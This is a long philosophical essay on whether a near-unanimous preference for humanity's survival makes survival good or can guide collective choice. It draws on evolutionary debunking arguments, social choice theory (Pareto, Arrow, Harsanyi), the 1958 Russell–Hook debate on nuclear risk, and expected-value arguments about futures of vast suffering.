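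People's answers may also not be independent. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements that are common across times and cultures, including that people have a reason to promote their own survival and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures that believed the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, leaving few descendants. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like ants, they might have valued their own survival only for its usefulness to the community.

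Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, selection has pushed people's judgements in directions unrelated to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Reflection would not correct the problem, because people can test their value judgements only against other value judgements, which selection has also shaped.

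Realists may answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was good. Parfit suggested that it might have favoured the ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street thinks it is simpler to say that judging life worthwhile led people to stay alive and have children, and would have done so whether or not the judgement was true. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the realists' explanation are flawed.

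The philosopher David Enoch gives a different reply on behalf of realism. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection favours judgements that help people survive, many of those judgements will be roughly true, even though they weren't selected for being true. This reply may help a realist defend other beliefs about value, but it can't help show that survival is good, because it assumes it.

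Constructivists, who think that what is good depends on people's own evaluative attitudes, have an easier answer. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she did after making all her value judgements consistent with one another. She can be wrong about a particular judgement, but there is no truth about value that her judgements as a whole could miss. Selection then supplied the materials from which values come, rather than distorting people's view of them. But agreement is then no longer evidence that something is good independently of what people value. If David Benatar, who thinks people should have no more children, would still reject survival after as much reflection as possible, everyone else's agreement would not show that he was wrong.

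Evolution also explains some parts of the preference better than others. Selection would readily produce a wish to stay alive and to protect one's children, but caring about strangers in the year 3000 would have done little for anyone's reproductive success. Consistent with this, researchers have found that only about a fifth of people show concern for all possible future generations. The concern that evolution explains least well is therefore also the least common, so there is little agreement about the distant future to serve as evidence.

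Culture may have had a similar effect. The Shakers, an American religious community, required celibacy, and only a handful of them are left. Communities that encouraged people to have children have left more descendants. People now alive may therefore want humanity to continue partly because they descend from such communities, which makes a survey of them a biased way to judge whether it should.

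The fact that natural selection gave people a preference for survival does not show that survival is not good. Selection also gave people their horror of pain, which many arguments for extinction rely on, so someone who distrusts every evolved judgement would have to distrust those arguments too. But the preference's origin does mean that the number of people who share it counts for much less than their reasons. If a thousand people want humanity to survive because they think human lives are usually worth living, the question is whether they are right about that.

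### Acting on a preference without agreeing about the good

People may be justified in acting together on a shared preference for survival even if the preference neither makes survival good nor shows that survival is good. Political philosophers have long asked how a law can be justified to citizens who have different values. On one common view, each citizen must have sufficient reason to accept the law. John Rawls thought that, on the most basic political questions, those reasons should be ones that citizens could share. Others, such as Gerald Gaus, let each citizen's reasons come from her own religion or philosophy.

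Gaus's approach suits the preference for survival well, since people want humanity to survive for many different reasons. Suppose a government requires laboratories to contain any virus that could kill everyone. A Muslim nurse may accept the rule because God forbids killing, and a physicist may accept it because he wants science to continue. The rule could be justified even to Benatar, who hopes humanity will die out, because he opposes killing people who are already alive.

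A tax on childless couples would be much harder to justify. The government could say the tax would help humanity survive, but this gives someone who thinks having children is wrong no reason to pay it. Public justification therefore applies to particular policies, so a shared preference for an outcome is not enough to justify every policy that would achieve it.

Being entitled to act on a preference also doesn't make the result good. If the members of a choir want to spend every Tuesday singing dull songs, they are free to do so, but the songs are still dull. If the singing keeps the neighbours awake, the members' agreement alone no longer entitles them to sing, because they have to take the neighbours into account. Humanity's survival will affect future people and vast numbers of animals, none of whom can agree to it now.

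Public justification is probably the most useful thing the shared preference can provide, but its conclusion differs from step 4. It can show that people are permitted to act together to prevent some kinds of extinction, but not that survival is good for them, unless one adopts a purely procedural view, on which the common good is whatever people choose in the right way.

### Whether nearly everyone could be wrong

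Very large majorities have been wrong about value before. For much of recorded history, most people who left an opinion on slavery accepted it, and few people recorded what the slaves thought. Parfit, who cared a great deal about preventing extinction, was unsure whether human history had been good. He imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and history ends when they die. Some pessimists would not consider this bad, since it would spare others the suffering in most people's lives. Parfit thought this "bleak view" had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that later generations would be able to prevent most human suffering.

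Parfit (2011), in *On What Matters*, was inclined to believe the past had contained more happiness than suffering. Crisp notes that Parfit also called himself only "weakly inclined" to think the past had been worth it, and added that this might be wishful thinking. Parfit (2017), in *On What Matters*, was more hopeful about the future. He thought later people might achieve great goods that nobody can now imagine, but he did not think these would justify past suffering.

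*On What Matters, Volume 2, by Derek Parfit* (2021) quotes the closing passage in which Parfit, despite his doubts, wrote that what matters most now is to "avoid ending human history". He thought that if there are no rational beings elsewhere, whether it will all have been worth it may depend on people and their successors. Even someone who thinks the past was bad therefore has a reason to keep going, provided the future is likely to be better.

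Mogensen separates the value of the future from the value of history as a whole, because the past will be the same whether or not humanity survives. This distinction matters for Kahane's argument in *Was evolution worth it?* (2022). Quadrillions of animals suffered during evolution, and many died painfully soon after birth. Kahane thinks it likely that the bad in the world already far outweighed the good when the first humans appeared, and doubts that people have made up for this or ever will. But extinction would not undo any of that suffering, and a good future would still make history as a whole better than it would otherwise be.

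Mogensen surveys theories of value and finds that most can be used either to defend humanity's survival or to question it, depending on what the future contains.

| What the theory values | How survival could be good | How survival could be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Future lives are worth living | Harm to animals outweighs the good in human lives |
| Welfare above a set threshold | Most lives are well above it | Many lives are worth living but fall below it |
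| Average welfare | Future lives raise the average | Future lives lower it |
| Equality | More people are equally well off | More people are worse off than others |
| Human excellence | Later achievements surpass earlier ones | Later generations fall below the earlier standard |
| Conserving valuable things | Humanity is worth conserving | People destroy other species |

Animals complicate several of these judgements. Many people think that chickens raised for meat have lives not worth living. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk disagree, noting that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. If the lives are slightly bad, it matters a great deal whether enough of them could outweigh any number of good human lives. On some theories they could not, because art, understanding and self-direction are goods of a higher kind.

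Humanity's effect on wild animals is harder still to judge. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28 per cent in about forty years, partly because of people. This was a great loss if the animals' lives were good, but not if most of them were miserable. And if only lives above a fairly high threshold add value, most wild animals' lives would make the world worse even if they were worth living. As Mogensen observes, humanity's tendency to reduce their numbers would then hardly count against it.

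Mogensen also examines a common belief that seems to favour extinction: adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. As Southan explains in *Summary*, this seems to imply that people should stop having children, because some of the children will be miserable and the happy ones will not make up for it. Mogensen tests this inference with three possible populations, in which the numbers stand for each person's lifetime welfare.

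| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | – | – |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed is better than Modest, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. Small is not better than Modest, because Modest only adds two lives worth living. If Small were better than Mixed, it would also have to be better than Modest, so Small cannot be better than Mixed. Someone who accepts the common belief therefore need not think that one miserable life makes it better to add nobody. But similar reasoning makes it hard for them to show that survival is better than extinction, because happy lives, which add nothing on this belief, can also cancel out other benefits.

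People who value humanity for its own sake face a different difficulty. In 1989 Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen takes him to mean that humanity no longer deserves the kind of care people give a great painting. A defender of humanity could answer that the victims were human too, and that their murder does not make them or their descendants less worth caring about.

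Crisp gives the most direct argument that the majority might be wrong. He asks whether any amount of happiness could make up for one hour of torture by electric shock, and thinks it as reasonable to say no as to say yes. A critic could imagine a series of pains, each slightly worse than the last, from a sore fingernail to the torture, and ask at what point happiness can no longer compensate. Crisp replies that people can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs make the difference.

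He also suspects that people favour survival partly because it is the status quo. To test this, he imagines being able to prevent a new world that would contain billions of excellent lives and billions of lives of excruciating suffering. Someone who would hesitate to let that world begin should ask why it seems so obvious that this one should continue. One answer is that ending this world would kill people, but no one would be killed if people simply stopped having children.

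Crisp claims only that pessimism is as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement, so his argument doesn't show that most people are wrong. Doubts about chickens and wild animals mainly concern whether survival would be good simply, while step 4 is about what is good for humanity. Torture is harder to set aside, because its future victims will be human. If "humanity" includes them, survival will not be good for every member, however many other people prefer it.

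## What unanimous rankings settle in collective choice

Step 6 of the survival argument is that the shared preference for survival is enough to guide what people do together. Most disputed policies would leave humanity alive, so the preference could guide decisions about them only if it helped people choose between futures in which humanity survives. Economists study such choices as problems of combining each person's ranking of the options, from best to worst, into one ranking for the whole group.

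### The Pareto principle

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the rule that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group should rank it higher. A stronger version also applies when some people are indifferent, as long as at least one person prefers the first outcome and nobody prefers the second. This version could therefore apply even though some survey participants are indifferent to extinction. But neither version applies if even one person prefers extinction. We can assume that nobody does, since that is the most favorable case for step 6.

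The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that only someone in favour of "systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, replies that it owes its appeal to two other principles. One is the democratic principle that governments should carry out what citizens unanimously decide. But people can decide unanimously on something they do not unanimously prefer. For example, all of a party's members might vote for the same dull candidate, some because they like him and others because they think their favourite would lose. The other is that what is better for everyone is better overall, but this is about people's welfare, not their preferences.

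*Pareto principle* quotes the philosopher John Broome, who calls the rule an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good in general. He would instead link people's preferences with what ought to happen, or the good of individuals with the general good. This criticism matters more for step 4 than for step 6, which needs only a rule about what people should do.

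### Three futures and extinction

Suppose people can bring about one of three futures. In F they live in small farming towns, in G they live in a single rich world state, and in H they live in separate nations that settle other planets. X is extinction. Three groups of equal size rank the four outcomes as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | F | G | H | X |
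| Group 2 | G | H | F | X |
| Group 3 | H | F | G | X |

Everyone puts X last, so the Pareto principle ranks all three futures above it. But it does not rank the futures against each other, because the groups disagree about every pair.

Majority voting does no better, because groups 1 and 3 prefer F to G, groups 1 and 2 prefer G to H, and groups 2 and 3 prefer H to F. Whichever future people choose, two-thirds of them prefer a particular alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If people vote on two futures first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the future. Starting with F against G leads to H, starting with G against H leads to F, and starting with H against F leads to G.

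A series of majority votes can even lead people to take a risk of extinction that none of them wants. Let F− be the farming towns of F with a small, avoidable risk of extinction added, and suppose each group ranks F− just below F. In the first vote, H beats F. G then beats H. Finally, F− beats G, because groups 1 and 3 prefer even the riskier towns to the world state. The voting ends with F−, although everyone prefers F, judges the risk correctly and votes sincerely.

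### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow proved that every voting method has some serious drawback, so switching to a different one would not fully solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a method of combining rankings might be required to meet.

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always ranks the options consistently, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
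3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
5. How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. A method that gives each future points for its place in people's rankings fails the fifth, because people can change the gap in points between F and G by moving H.

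If everyone is sure to put extinction last, a method no longer has to work for every possible ranking. This does not help much, because Arrow's result still holds if people might rank just three options, here F, G and H, in any order. Even if people also agreed to reject a thousand other outcomes, they would have the same difficulty with these three.

The difficulty would disappear if people's rankings varied less. For example, if the futures differed only in how much technology people used, and everyone preferred futures closer to their own ideal amount, majority preferences would never form a cycle. This would result from people's agreement about how to compare the futures, not from their shared preference for survival.

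Another possibility is to relax the second condition, so that F can tie with G, and G with H, without F tying with H. Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions stay in place, this leaves only methods that give power to an "oligarchy". The whole group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never if any of them prefers the reverse. If everyone is an oligarch, the method treats everyone equally, but it ranks F, G and H as tied and settles only that each is better than X.

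### Choosing without a best option

Amartya Sen thinks people can often make a reasonable choice without a complete ranking. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which has no other option ranked above it. If the group ranks only the pairs on which everyone agrees, F, G and H are all maximal, but none is optimal. Sen recalls the fable of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, even though eating either would have been better than starving.

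Sen calls an incomplete ranking of this kind a partial ordering and considers it the natural basis for social decisions. He hopes that people will reason together first and so agree on more. He points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both demand an end to slavery without sharing an idea of the perfect society, since Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets. People could likewise agree to prevent extinction without agreeing on what the future should be like.

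A review of Sen's *The Idea of Justice* in La Vie des idées expresses doubt that such varied people would agree even on ridding the world of famines and epidemics. People are more likely to agree on avoiding extinction than on most goals, but this agreement is less useful than the one about slavery, because abolition was a specific reform, while there are countless ways to avoid extinction and people rank them differently. The agreement settles a choice only when little else is at stake, as in deciding whether to destroy the last samples of a virus that could kill everyone and has no other use.

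Sen's approach at least rules out F− when F is available, since everyone prefers F. But if people can have only F− or the perfectly safe world state, G, the partial ordering does not rank the two, because groups 1 and 3 prefer F− and group 2 prefers G. So even without any disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, a unanimous preference for survival does not show that people should choose the safest future.

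The comparison with Buridan's ass is also imperfect. The ass would have been content with either haystack, but if people choose F, group 2 gets the future it ranks lowest of the three and could reasonably ask why the choice was fair. People might draw lots, take turns or strike a bargain, but they would need some reason to accept the result beyond their shared preference against extinction.

### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

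Arrow used only the order in which people rank the options, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi also used information about which gambles people would accept. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an example. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and is just as happy with a strawberry as with an even chance of a banana or a coconut. On that person's scale, the strawberry is exactly halfway between the other two. The numbers on such a scale are called utilities.

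Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle for risky options. From these assumptions he proved that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Here is how this might work for the three groups, with each group's favourite future at 10 and extinction at 0.

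| | F | G | H | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 21 | 16 | 0 |

The 9 means that group 1 would be as happy with G for certain as with a 90 per cent chance of F and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If all the groups count equally, G comes first. But if group 3 counts double, H comes first with 26, ahead of F and G with 23 each. The theorem does not supply the weights. To choose them, people would have to decide how group 3's 10 compares with group 1's, which is the kind of comparison Arrow rejected.

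Sen objected that the utilities may not measure welfare either. A cautious person might value each extra unit of welfare less than the last, so that their utility is, say, the square root of their welfare. Two people with a welfare of 5 each would then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one had 10 and the other 0, total utility would be only 3.2, although total welfare is the same. Ranking outcomes by total utility would therefore favour the worse off, not just greater total welfare.

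Harsanyi's theorem can therefore rank F, G and H if people can agree on the weights. The shared preference against extinction doesn't affect that ranking, because every group gives X the same score.

The theorem is also difficult to apply when one option is extinction, because it assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. Most of the people who would live in the farming towns would never exist if humanity died out. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, hold that it is meaningless to say how good a risky option is for someone who would not be alive in every possible case. One could apply the theorem only to people now alive, since they exist on either option even if some would die early, but then the people whose existence depends on the choice would not count.

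Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, reach a similar sum for populations that vary, starting only from comparisons between lives that are certain to exist. Suppose Bob will exist either way, but Ann will exist only if a fair coin lands heads. One policy gives Bob a welfare of 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and another gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. Ann's welfare on heads is 1 under both. The second policy is better because Bob has the same chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets 9 instead of 7, while nothing changes for Ann.

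This avoids asking whether Ann would be better off existing, but the final sum still needs a "critical level", the welfare above which adding a person makes the world better. Suppose a billion future people would each have a welfare of 3. On the simplest version of the sum, they add 3 billion to the value of survival if the critical level is 0, but subtract 2 billion if it is 5. A unanimous preference for survival among people now alive does not determine this level.

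### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Harsanyi also assumed that people agree on how likely each result is. Mongin argues that when they don't, even a unanimous preference may carry no weight. He uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on a choice when people's reasons for it conflict.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and technology to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect only a little traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave their traditions intact. They all want the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and about what would be good. He concludes that an organisation offering to pay for it should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

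Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to him, so both prefer to fight. But they cannot both have an 85 per cent chance of winning. If they thought the odds were even, the duel would be worth −2 to each, and both would prefer not to fight.

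People could agree about humanity's survival in the same way. Suppose two believers from rival faiths both expect one of their faiths to rule the world eventually, and each is 90 per cent sure that it will be his own. Each values a future under his own faith at +10, a future under the other at −20 and extinction at 0.

| Chance each gives his own faith | Value of survival to each |
|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = +7 |
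| 50% | (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 20) = −5 |

In a survey, both men would say they want humanity to survive. If they came to think the odds were even, both would prefer extinction. No shared estimate of the odds would lead both to prefer survival, because each would need his own faith to have more than a two-thirds chance. Whatever the true odds are, the values of survival to the two men add up to −10.

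Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that would exclude such cases. A unanimous preference counts only if there is some single belief that, if everyone held it, would still lead each of them to prefer the same option. The two believers' preference fails this test, but it would pass if each valued a future under the other faith at −5 instead of −20, since survival would then be worth 2.5 to both at even odds.

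Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle differently, requiring the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also agree on the probabilities involved. From this they prove that the group's estimate of any probability must be a weighted combination of its members' estimates, and its utilities a weighted combination of theirs. If the two believers count equally, the group puts the chance of each faith winning at 50 per cent, the average of 90 and 10. It then ranks survival below extinction, although both members prefer survival.

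*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that, even when a group's members agree on probabilities, the restricted principle can make the group follow a preference that they would all give up if they pooled their private information. For example, two laboratories might each have discovered a different one of the two steps needed to make a deadly virus. Each thinks that nobody knows the other step, so both consider the danger small. If they shared their discoveries, both would see that it was large.

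### Replies on behalf of the agreement

None of this shows that extinction would be better. As Mongin points out, calling a unanimous preference spurious does not commit anyone to the opposite preference. Gilboa and colleagues likewise argue only that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

An agreement may also bind people even if their reasons for making it conflict. Two people who bet on a horse race have contradictory beliefs, but the loser still has to pay. The two believers might likewise sign a treaty never to release a virus that could kill everyone. Each would then have a duty to the other to keep it, even though each signed hoping for a victory that only one of them can have. This argument relies on the democratic principle that Mongin separates from the Pareto principle, because the duty comes from what the believers decided,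 not from what they preferred.

But people who answer a survey have not promised anything. A treaty between the believers would also be fragile, because a believer whose confidence fell below two-thirds would regret signing. That fragility would make it similar to the truce that Rawls contrasted with an overlapping consensus.

A better reply may be that most people are not like the two believers. Americans told Coleman and colleagues why they thought extinction would be bad, and none of their main reasons depended on a particular side winning. Someone who values a rival's future at even +1 will prefer survival whatever the odds. Each of the three groups in the earlier example likewise ranks its least favourite future above extinction. They may be badly wrong about which future is coming, but correcting them would not change their preference for survival.

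It is hard to tell how many real people are like the three groups, because "survival" covers a mixture of possible futures, some much better than others. Suppose a woman gives humanity a 70 per cent chance of a good future, which she values at 10, a 20 per cent chance of a mediocre one at 1, and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one at −30. Survival is then worth 7 + 0.2 − 3 = 4.2 to her. Her brother values each future as she does but puts the chances at 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Survival is worth 5 + 0.2 − 9 = −3.8 to him, so they disagree about whether humanity should survive even though they have the same values.

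A survey could reduce this problem by describing particular futures and asking people to compare each with extinction, but it could not remove it, because a description always leaves something out. Mongin sees merit in the criticism that what economists call final outcomes are really bundles of further uncertain outcomes. The farming towns in F might be kind or cruel, so two people who both rank F above extinction may be imagining very different towns.

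## Fates worse than extinction and the price of survival

People who picture the same futures and agree on the odds can still want opposite policies. Suppose Ines and Tom both rank a great future first, a modest but safe one second, and extinction last. On a scale where the great future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, let s be the value of the modest future. Ines puts s at 0.95 because she thinks a quiet life in a safe world is nearly as good as anything people could achieve. Tom puts it at only 0.3 because he thinks such a world would waste most of what people could do.

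Someone then proposes a project that will either bring about the great future or kill everyone. If the risk of extinction is r, the project's expected value is 1 − r, so it beats the modest future only if r is less than 1 − s.

| | Value of the modest future | Highest acceptable risk | Choice if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.95 | 5% | Refuses, since 0.8 is less than 0.95 |
| Tom | 0.3 | 70% | Accepts, since 0.8 is more than 0.3 |

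Ines and Tom would rank the three outcomes identically in a survey, yet they make opposite choices. Tom may dread extinction as much as Ines does, but he sees less to lose by giving up the modest future. Neither has made a mistake that more information would correct. Real people probably differ as widely, since the typical American in one survey would make preventing extinction the top priority only if its probability reached 30 per cent.

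### Hook, Russell and Jaspers

In 1958 the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell debated a real choice of this kind in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. According to Worldview's 1958 editorial *The Quick and the Dead*, the campaign thought the West should risk temporary Soviet dominance to avoid a nuclear war that would destroy humanity.

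In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls that Hook thought Soviet rule of the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for humanity to end. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that it may be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. His example was Genghis Khan's horrible reign, which came only a generation before Kublai Khan's admirable one. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples of the opposite and that his own argument was not a logical one, but he thought most people would find it convincing.

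Russell argued in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) that people had eventually reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, he wrote, later generations might improve it, but nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". He thought dying for a good cause was noble only if the death promoted the cause. In his view, a nuclear war could not promote liberty, because any survivors would probably live under strict rationing and despotic governments, or among bands of plunderers.

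He also asked who was entitled to take the risk, and denied that disliking Communism gave anyone the right to kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes a similar passage from his 1959 book on nuclear war, in which he wrote that those who think no world is better than a Communist one should question their right to impose that opinion on everyone else by "the infliction of the death penalty upon all of them". This argument works even if tyranny is worse than death for some people, because a person who would rather die than live as a slave still can't make that choice for others.

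Hook described his position less starkly than Russell did. In *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) expected no nuclear war as long as the West was ready to fight one. He denied that war and surrender were the only alternatives, because the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, people might end up "both Red and Dead", since China might one day turn nuclear weapons on the Soviet Union. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

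Much of the dispute was therefore about the odds. Suppose both men had valued peace with liberty at 1, life under tyranny at 0.5 and extinction at 0. If deterrence carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, it would be worth 0.9, and both should have preferred it to surrender even though both ranked tyranny above extinction. But Russell thought a war that was unlikely in any given month would become almost certain if the standoff continued. A risk of 2 per cent a year would add up to about 64 per cent over fifty years. Deterrence would then be worth about 0.36, and surrender would be the better choice if it carried no risk of extinction. Hook thought surrender did carry that risk. According to The Harvard Crimson, Russell's 1959 book never recommended surrender.

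Hook also objected on moral grounds to people who thought survival justified any wrong. If fear of death justified giving in to Stalin's successors, he argued, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight. But most of them risked their lives for people who would live on, whereas a nuclear war might leave nobody to benefit. Hook was more persuasive when he compared the nuclear threat to a shipwreck. Even if everyone aboard will probably drown, the passengers are not entitled to do whatever they like to reach the lifeboats.

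The German philosopher Karl Jaspers also published a book on the bomb in 1958. Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers considered totalitarian rule as great a danger as the bomb and refused to accept one to avoid the other. He thought that people without freedom merely survive as organisms, and that humanity may risk its existence for a life worth living.

The political theorist Hans Morgenthau admired the book, but his essay on nuclear death raises a problem for it. People who sacrifice their lives usually hope that others will benefit, or at least remember the sacrifice. A nuclear war could destroy the society they died for, along with everyone who might have remembered them. If Morgenthau was right, it may make sense to risk human extinction for freedom, but only in the hope that extinction will not happen.

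### Futures of vast suffering

Russell's hope depends on tyrannies ending, but some people now worry about terrible futures that might never end. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider futures in which people have dreadful lives they cannot escape, or in which powerful beings greatly harm others. If humanity or its successors spread through space, many more beings could suffer than have ever lived on Earth.

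Even a small chance of such a future can make extinction preferable. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a terrible future −w, and let q be the chance that survival leads to the terrible one. The expected value of survival is then (1 − q) − qw, which is positive only if q is less than 1/(1 + w).

| How bad the terrible future is (w) | Survival beats extinction if its chance is below |
|---|---|
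| As bad as the good one is good (1) | 50% |
| Nine times as bad (9) | 10% |
| Ninety-nine times as bad (99) | 1% |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is probably good, or at least not bad, on most views that judge actions by their results. They expect powerful future beings to want some of the things that people today would value after reflection, along with others that are neither good nor bad. They think it very unlikely that such beings would want exactly what people today would consider terrible. But indifference can also do great harm. They point out that people built factory farms because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer.

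They also imagined humanity spreading through space much as it is now, along with farmed and wild animals. Whether this future was good depended on a technical choice about how much each animal's welfare counts. It came out good when they weighted welfare by an animal's number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. Taking the square root makes the suffering of small wild animals matter far more, because an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human then counts for a hundredth as much as a human, rather than a ten-thousandth.

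Brauner and Grosse-Holz see little value in keeping humanity going just to leave the choice to later generations. Most of the suffering they fear would occur in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious beings, who would make worse decisions than people would today. This also counts against Russell's appeal to hope, since people living under such beings may know why their suffering should end and still be unable to end it.

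On the other hand, they note that many efforts to prevent extinction also make peace and cooperation more likely, which should reduce the chance of a terrible future. And if humanity died out, aliens or an AI system that had escaped human control might fill the universe with something worse. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering therefore can't assume that extinction would prevent it.

### Whether the preference is unconditional

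Russell had not always been willing to put peace first. In an October 1945 article, he said he would prefer "all the chaos of war" with atomic bombs to worldwide rule by a government like the Nazis' (quoted in Lackey 1984, *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*). He was willing to accept a catastrophe to keep humanity from surviving under such a government, though extinction was not at stake because nobody then had enough bombs to cause it.

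Most people would probably attach some condition to their preference for survival too. If the only alternative to extinction were for everyone to be tortured forever, it is hard to believe that nearly everyone would still choose survival. A strong preference can still be conditional. A man may want almost nothing more than for his marriage to last, but not if his wife starts beating their children.

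Step 2 of the survival argument should therefore say that almost everyone prefers that humanity survive, as long as the future is not too terrible. This is easier to believe than the original version, but people disagree about what is too terrible. By Russell's account, Hook thought permanent Soviet rule would be too terrible, while Russell thought people could live through it and hope for better. To decide between them, people would have to agree on how much a life without freedom is worth, but they were supposed to be able to value survival without settling such questions.

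### Carr on the common interest in peace

The British historian E. H. Carr distrusted appeals to interests that everyone supposedly shares. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he criticised writers who assumed that because every nation had an interest in peace, any nation that disturbed it must be irrational or wicked. He argued that this assumption hid a conflict between nations that wanted to keep the existing order and nations that wanted to change it, though both wanted to do so without fighting.

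Britain and France were broadly content with the settlement after the First World War, so for them peace meant keeping what they had. Germany had lost territory in that settlement. It had also gained a great deal from its wars in 1866 and 1870, and many Germans blamed their later suffering on losing a war rather than on war itself. The French writer Raymond Aron saw a similar conflict in the Cold War. Worldview quotes his remark that "the West wants a military status quo and Moscow wants a political one".

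Survival is less open to this charge than peace is. A state can hope to gain from winning a war, but not from human extinction. Survival also doesn't favour any particular border or government, whereas peace usually leaves the existing ones in place.

The United States and the Soviet Union could both sincerely say they wanted humanity to survive, but they disagreed about how to control atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. Hook cited the offer as evidence of American good faith. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. The American plan would have left the Soviet Union exposed in the meantime, while the Soviet proposal would have required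 the Americans to disarm before they could check whether anyone was cheating.

Carr's argument is therefore stronger against particular plans than against survival as an aim. One way to judge a plan is to ask whether the government proposing it would accept the same terms in the other side's position.

### When everyone wants the same thing and nobody acts

Russell urged East and West to see the hydrogen bomb, rather than each other, as their enemy. Lackey doubts that this appeal to mutual interest could be enough, because of a comparison Russell himself made in 1959 to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with driver A's number first.

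| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, both drivers consider a crash the worst outcome. But if one driver is sure that the other will swerve to survive, the first does best by driving on. A government that everyone knows will do anything to survive may similarly encourage its opponents to threaten it. This was part of Hook's case against unilateral disarmament.

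States can also fail to act on a shared interest when nobody is threatening anyone. Suppose each of ten states can pay 4 for a precaution that is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and gains 6. But a state that pays 4 gets back only 1 from its own payment, whatever the others do.

| Other states that pay | Result for a state that pays | Result for a state that does not |
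|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 4 |
| Nine | 6 | 9 |

Each state does better by not paying, so if each considers only its own gain, nobody pays and everyone gets 0. This can happen even if all ten governments want humanity to survive and understand that they would be better off if everyone paid. Precautions against extinction are vulnerable to this problem because they are public goods, which states can benefit from without paying.

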